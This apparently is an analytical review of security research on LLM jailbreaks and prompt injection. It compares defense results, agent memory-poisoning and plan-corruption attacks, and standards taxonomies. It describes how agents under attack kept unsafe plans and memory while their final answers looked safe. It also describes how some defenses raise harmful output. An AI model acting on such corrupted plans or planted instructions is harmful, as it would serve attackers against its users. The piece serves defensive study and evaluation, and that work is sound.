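Their agent has tools, retrieval, memory and a slot for a defense. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, decides which tools to use. Either the same model or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes the final response. Mia and colleagues ran three sets of tests:

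- Plain requests from the XSTest benchmark, 250 harmless and 200 harmful, with both models and 16 defenses.
- Nine jailbreak attacks on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, with Llama only and the same 16 defenses.
- Three attacks on harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, with Llama only and four defenses.

GPT-5-mini judged the responses, and people checked the verdicts in the nine-attack test. The table gives the Llama results for some of the defenses.

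| Defense | Harmful answers to plain requests | Average success of nine attacks | Harmless requests refused | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.6 s |
| Self-Eval | 3.5% | 17.8% | 5.2% | 14.4 s |
| Self-Reminder | 2.0% | 6.4% | 22.0% | 14.7 s |
| SafeProbing | 2.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 15.5 s |
| Aligner | 23.8% | 4.2% | 16.4% | 93.5 s |
| Paraphrase | 6.5% | 0.7% | 33.2% | 41.5 s |
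| Prompt Guard | 0% | 0% | 100% | 14.2 s |

Mia and colleagues' conclusion that extra defenses may add little holds for plain requests, where the undefended model gave harmful answers only 2.5% of the time, but not for jailbreaks. All 16 defenses lowered the average jailbreak success rate, from 34% to 21% or less. SafeProbing, which checks for signs of harm while the model generates its answer, prevented 85% of the successful jailbreaks. It also refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the undefended model and added about two seconds.

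The paper's overall ranking uses only the plain requests, which explains why using no defense ranks second for Llama and third for Qwen. The nine-attack results are more useful to a developer who expects jailbreak attempts.

Some of the other figures are doubtful. Prompt Guard and another defense, Robust Aligned, refused all 250 harmless requests with both models. Robust Aligned still let through 24% of the harmful requests disguised as code, so it may have been set up incorrectly. In the Qwen results, Self-Reminder and Self-Eval have the same token counts to two decimal places (2,281.00 in total and 1,059.25 for reasoning), probably because of a copying error. Token counts make up 60% of the efficiency score for Qwen, and Self-Reminder ranks first overall by less than two points.

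### Safe answers from agents with unsafe plans

In the third set of tests, Mia and colleagues also recorded what happened before the final response. One attack plants harmful material in the agent's memory, and another breaks a harmful task into steps to corrupt the agent's plan. The defense in the table, Self-Eval, uses a model to check for harmful content.

| Condition | Harmful final responses | Unsafe memory entries | Unsafe plans |
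|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defense | 13.46% | Not applicable | 26.00% |
| Memory attack, no defense | 17.31% | 93.18% | Not reported |
| Memory attack, Self-Eval | 0% | 95.65% | Not reported |
| Planning attack, no defense | 11.54% | Not reported | 91.49% |
| Planning attack, Self-Eval | 0% | Not reported | 93.62% |

With Self-Eval, judged by the final responses alone, both attacks seemed to fail completely, but almost all of the memory entries and plans were still unsafe. The defense didn't cause this, since the figures were about as high without it. The small increases are consistent with a change from 41 of 44 memory entries being unsafe to 44 of 46, and from 43 of 47 plans to 44 of 47.

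The test's design partly determines the memory result, because the attack works by putting unsafe entries in memory and a check on the final response can't remove them. The planning result is more informative because there is a baseline of 26% unsafe plans, which the attack raised to 91%.

It is less clear how much harm these failures did. The final-response rates are all consistent with a test of 52 tasks, in which case the memory attack raised the number of harmful responses from seven to nine and the planning attack lowered it to six. Unsafe plans could still matter if the agent acted on them through its tools. However, 75% of the tool interactions were unsafe before any attack, because the benchmark's tasks are themselves harmful. That share was 68% under the planning attack, so this measure can't show that the attack led to more unsafe actions.

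In the nine-attack test, 17.8% of attacks succeeded against Self-Eval, so its 0% result doesn't apply to jailbreaks in general either. The rate was 44% for an attack that improves prompts through simulated evolution. Self-Eval added less than a second to the response time for the plain requests, but increased it from 122 to 503 seconds under the planning attack.

### Which earlier conclusions held

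Two defenses and two types of attack appear in both the robustness SoK and the agentic-jailbreak SoK. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each defense removed, using the robustness SoK's definition for both papers.

| Attack | Defense | Llama-3-8B, robustness SoK | Llama-3.1-8B, agentic-jailbreak SoK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model refines the prompt | Self-Reminder | 78% | 73% |
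| A second model refines the prompt | Aligner | 15% | 64% |
| The request is in a cipher | Self-Reminder | 100% | 100% |
| The request is in a cipher | Aligner | 0% | 100% |

The Self-Reminder results match closely, but the Aligner results don't. The rule from medical research, which calls for an update when an effect changes by at least half, would flag both Aligner figures. The papers used different versions of Llama, different requests and different judges, so the mismatch doesn't prove that either team made a mistake. The counts in the newer test are also small. The refinement attack succeeded on 11 of 50 requests with no defense, four with Aligner and three with Self-Reminder.

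The next table extends the comparison to some of the main conclusions in the other reviews.

| Earlier conclusion | Source | Result in the agentic-jailbreak SoK |
|---|---|---|
| A safety reminder protects a well-aligned model at little cost | Robustness SoK | Upheld for protection and speed; revised for refusals, which rose from 8% to 22% of harmless requests |
| Rewriting answers is slow and makes them worse | Robustness SoK | Upheld: responses took almost seven times as long, and the utility score fell from 76% to 45% |
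| Rewriting answers protects less well than other defenses | Robustness SoK | Contradicted: Aligner was among the strongest against the nine attacks |
| Screening prompts is the best defense | Robustness SoK | Untested for Hidden State Guard, the main evidence for it |
| Guardrails should be judged on security, efficiency and utility together | Guardrail SoK | Upheld: Prompt Guard stopped every attack by refusing everything |
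| White-box attacks do worse than universal prompts | Attack-versus-defense study | Mixed: the two white-box attacks had the highest and lowest success rates, 76% and 0% |
| Readable gradient-based attacks do poorly on well-aligned models | Yi survey | Untested: the only gradient-based attack adds unreadable text |
| New defenses are of limited use against adaptive attacks | Shayegani and colleagues | Untested: the nine attacks were standard published ones |

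*SoK: Prompt Hacking of Large Language Models* is missing because its main contributions are definitions, which an experiment can't refute. It gives leaking and injection separate categories and sorts responses into five classes. Mia and colleagues use neither scheme. They exclude injections that break no safety policy, and their judge scores an answer to a harmful request as either a success or a failure.

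The SoK papers have more re-tested claims in the table, partly because they made claims about particular defenses, so they had more chances to be proved right or wrong. Choosing different conclusions would change the totals, so a survival rate calculated from so few claims would mean little.

Hong and colleagues' finding that a defense can backfire also has some support. With Llama, Aligner raised the share of harmful answers to plain requests from 2.5% to 23.8%, perhaps by rewriting refusals into answers. Hong and colleagues' result for RPO, the optimized safety text, was only partly confirmed. RPO raised harmful answers to plain requests from 2.5% to 6.5%, but it cut the average success rate of the nine attacks from 34% to 10%, whereas they had found a slight increase under attack.

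In the nine-attack test, four of the 144 combinations of attack and defense did slightly worse than no defense, by one to three responses out of 50. Chance could easily produce differences this small. Finding such results here makes it more suspicious that the robustness SoK reported no negative results among 130.

All of the jailbreak evidence comes from one small model, which Meta released in July 2024. Results from one model can contradict a claim that a defense works everywhere but can't establish it, so "upheld" in the table means that a conclusion held once more under similar conditions. The results for plain requests cover two models and differ a great deal between them. PARDEN, a defense that asks the model to repeat its own answer, let through 44% of harmful requests with Qwen and 2.5% with Llama. Hosted frontier models could differ further.

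The finding about unsafe plans and memory is easier to generalize because it concerns what a test can detect. A test that examines only the final response can't detect an unsafe plan in any model. The success rates in the guardrail SoK, the robustness SoK and the attack-versus-defense study all depend on final responses, so they remain valid for chatbots but are incomplete for agents.

### What standards bodies adopted

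The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. MITRE, a US nonprofit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition since 2023.

Damianakis and Psounis find that these organizations divide prompt injection differently and share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection. That distinction comes from a research paper rather than a review. In *Not What You've Signed Up For* (February 2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and showed that an attacker could plant instructions in material that an application would later retrieve, without typing anything into it.

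None of the six reviews introduced the distinction between direct and indirect injection. OWASP's first list, from August 2023, already included it, and the earliest of the six, by Shayegani and colleagues, appeared that October. Reviews may have helped to popularize the distinction after that.

*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* distinguishes hijacking an application's goal from leaking its hidden prompt. Damianakis and Psounis attribute this distinction to a 2022 paper by Perez and Ribeiro, which was original research rather than a review. The researcher who names a new attack usually names the category too, because reviewers can only classify attacks that someone has already described.

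Counting the standards against the symposium papers would be unfair. NIST published an edition of its taxonomy in March 2025, three months before the guardrail SoK became public and more than a year before the robustness SoK. The NIST document is also a literature review with its own categories, so NIST had less need to adopt those of another review.

Researchers also borrow from standards and companies. Mia and colleagues describe TrinityGuard, which monitors groups of agents and organizes risks using OWASP's work. Damianakis and Psounis use documents from OpenAI and other developers to rank the sources of a model's input by how much the model should trust them. A company has an influence that a reviewer lacks because it can enforce such a ranking in its own models.

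### The age of the tested models

Feiyue Xu and colleagues posted the robustness SoK in May 2026. They tested models ranging from GPT-3.5-Turbo, released in 2023, to several from 2025. Their version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is dated 19 February 2025, 15 months before the paper appeared. Developers had released several generations of models by then. Hong and colleagues' tests include GPT-5.2, and by October 2026 Damianakis and Psounis were using Claude Opus 5.5 to label attacks.

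Peer review explains only part of the delay. About eleven or six of the 15 months came after submission, depending on which of the symposium's two deadlines the paper met. Feiyue Xu and colleagues date their own paper to 2025 in their comparison table, so a preprint could have reached readers sooner.

Other reviews suggest that the choice of models matters at least as much as delay from peer review. The attack-versus-defense study appeared in February 2024 with results for a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo from November 2023, three months earlier. The agentic-jailbreak SoK has no confirmed peer review, but its results for nine attacks come from a model that was 26 months old. Mia and colleagues ran their experiments on two graphics processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each, which limited the size of the models they could run themselves.

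The robustness SoK's measurements have dated more than its methods because the models it tested are old. Someone choosing a model in October 2026 has little use for the average attack success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A researcher might want it as a historical baseline, but would have to check which figure is correct, because the paper's text and table disagree. The text puts the average for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-mini at about 17%, while the table gives 23.2% for Claude and 16.8% for o1-mini.

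The general method is still useful because it does not depend on a particular model. A later team can run a fixed set of attacks with and without each defense, record the cost, and check performance on harmless tasks. Feiyue Xu and colleagues warn that benchmarks can become outdated as developers improve their models, and call for "living benchmarks" that researchers would keep updating.

The three measures that they introduced have weaker prospects. The stability and concentration scores can both make an attack that rarely works look good. The third, depth of disruption, compares what happens inside a model when an attack succeeds and when it fails:

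$$\mu = \mathrm{dist}(\bar{h}_{\text{success}},\ \bar{h}_{\text{failure}}).$$

Each layer of a model represents a prompt as a list of numbers. The measure is the distance, at one layer, between $\bar{h}_{\text{success}}$, the average of these lists for prompts that succeeded, and $\bar{h}_{\text{failure}}$, the average for prompts that failed. Feiyue Xu and colleagues found that this distance was largest in the last layers for most attacks, which could help someone design a detector.

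Researchers need access to a model's internals to calculate this measure, so those outside the company can't do so for closed models such as Claude. The measure is undefined if all prompts succeed or all fail, and unreliable when either group is very small. For example, an attack with a 97% success rate on 200 requests leaves only six failures to average.

The symposium's reviewers expected the robustness SoK to be "a strong reference point for future work". Four months after it appeared, Mia and colleagues mentioned its evaluation framework only briefly and used none of the three new measures in their experiments. Four months is too short to conclude that nobody will use them, especially since Mia and colleagues may have planned their experiments before the SoK came out.

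### An SoK paper from 2018

The SoK papers on language models are too recent to show what later work keeps over the long term, but an earlier one on machine learning is old enough. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues published *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2018. They organized attacks by whether they happen while a model is being trained or in use, and also considered whether the attacker wants to violate confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three traditional goals of computer security.

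These categories still work for attacks the paper doesn't mention. A prompt injection that steals a user's email violates confidentiality, and one that makes a support bot recommend a competitor violates integrity. Damianakis and Psounis list this three-part division among the principles later researchers have used to classify attacks on language models.

Papernot and colleagues deserve only part of the credit, because the three goals are much older than their paper and other researchers had already applied them to machine learning. The part of the paper that has lasted is a set of categories rather than measurements, so it isn't evidence that re-testing makes a review last. A descriptive survey could have used the same categories. They are also too broad to help anyone choose a defense, since nearly every attack on a support bot would fall under integrity or confidentiality.
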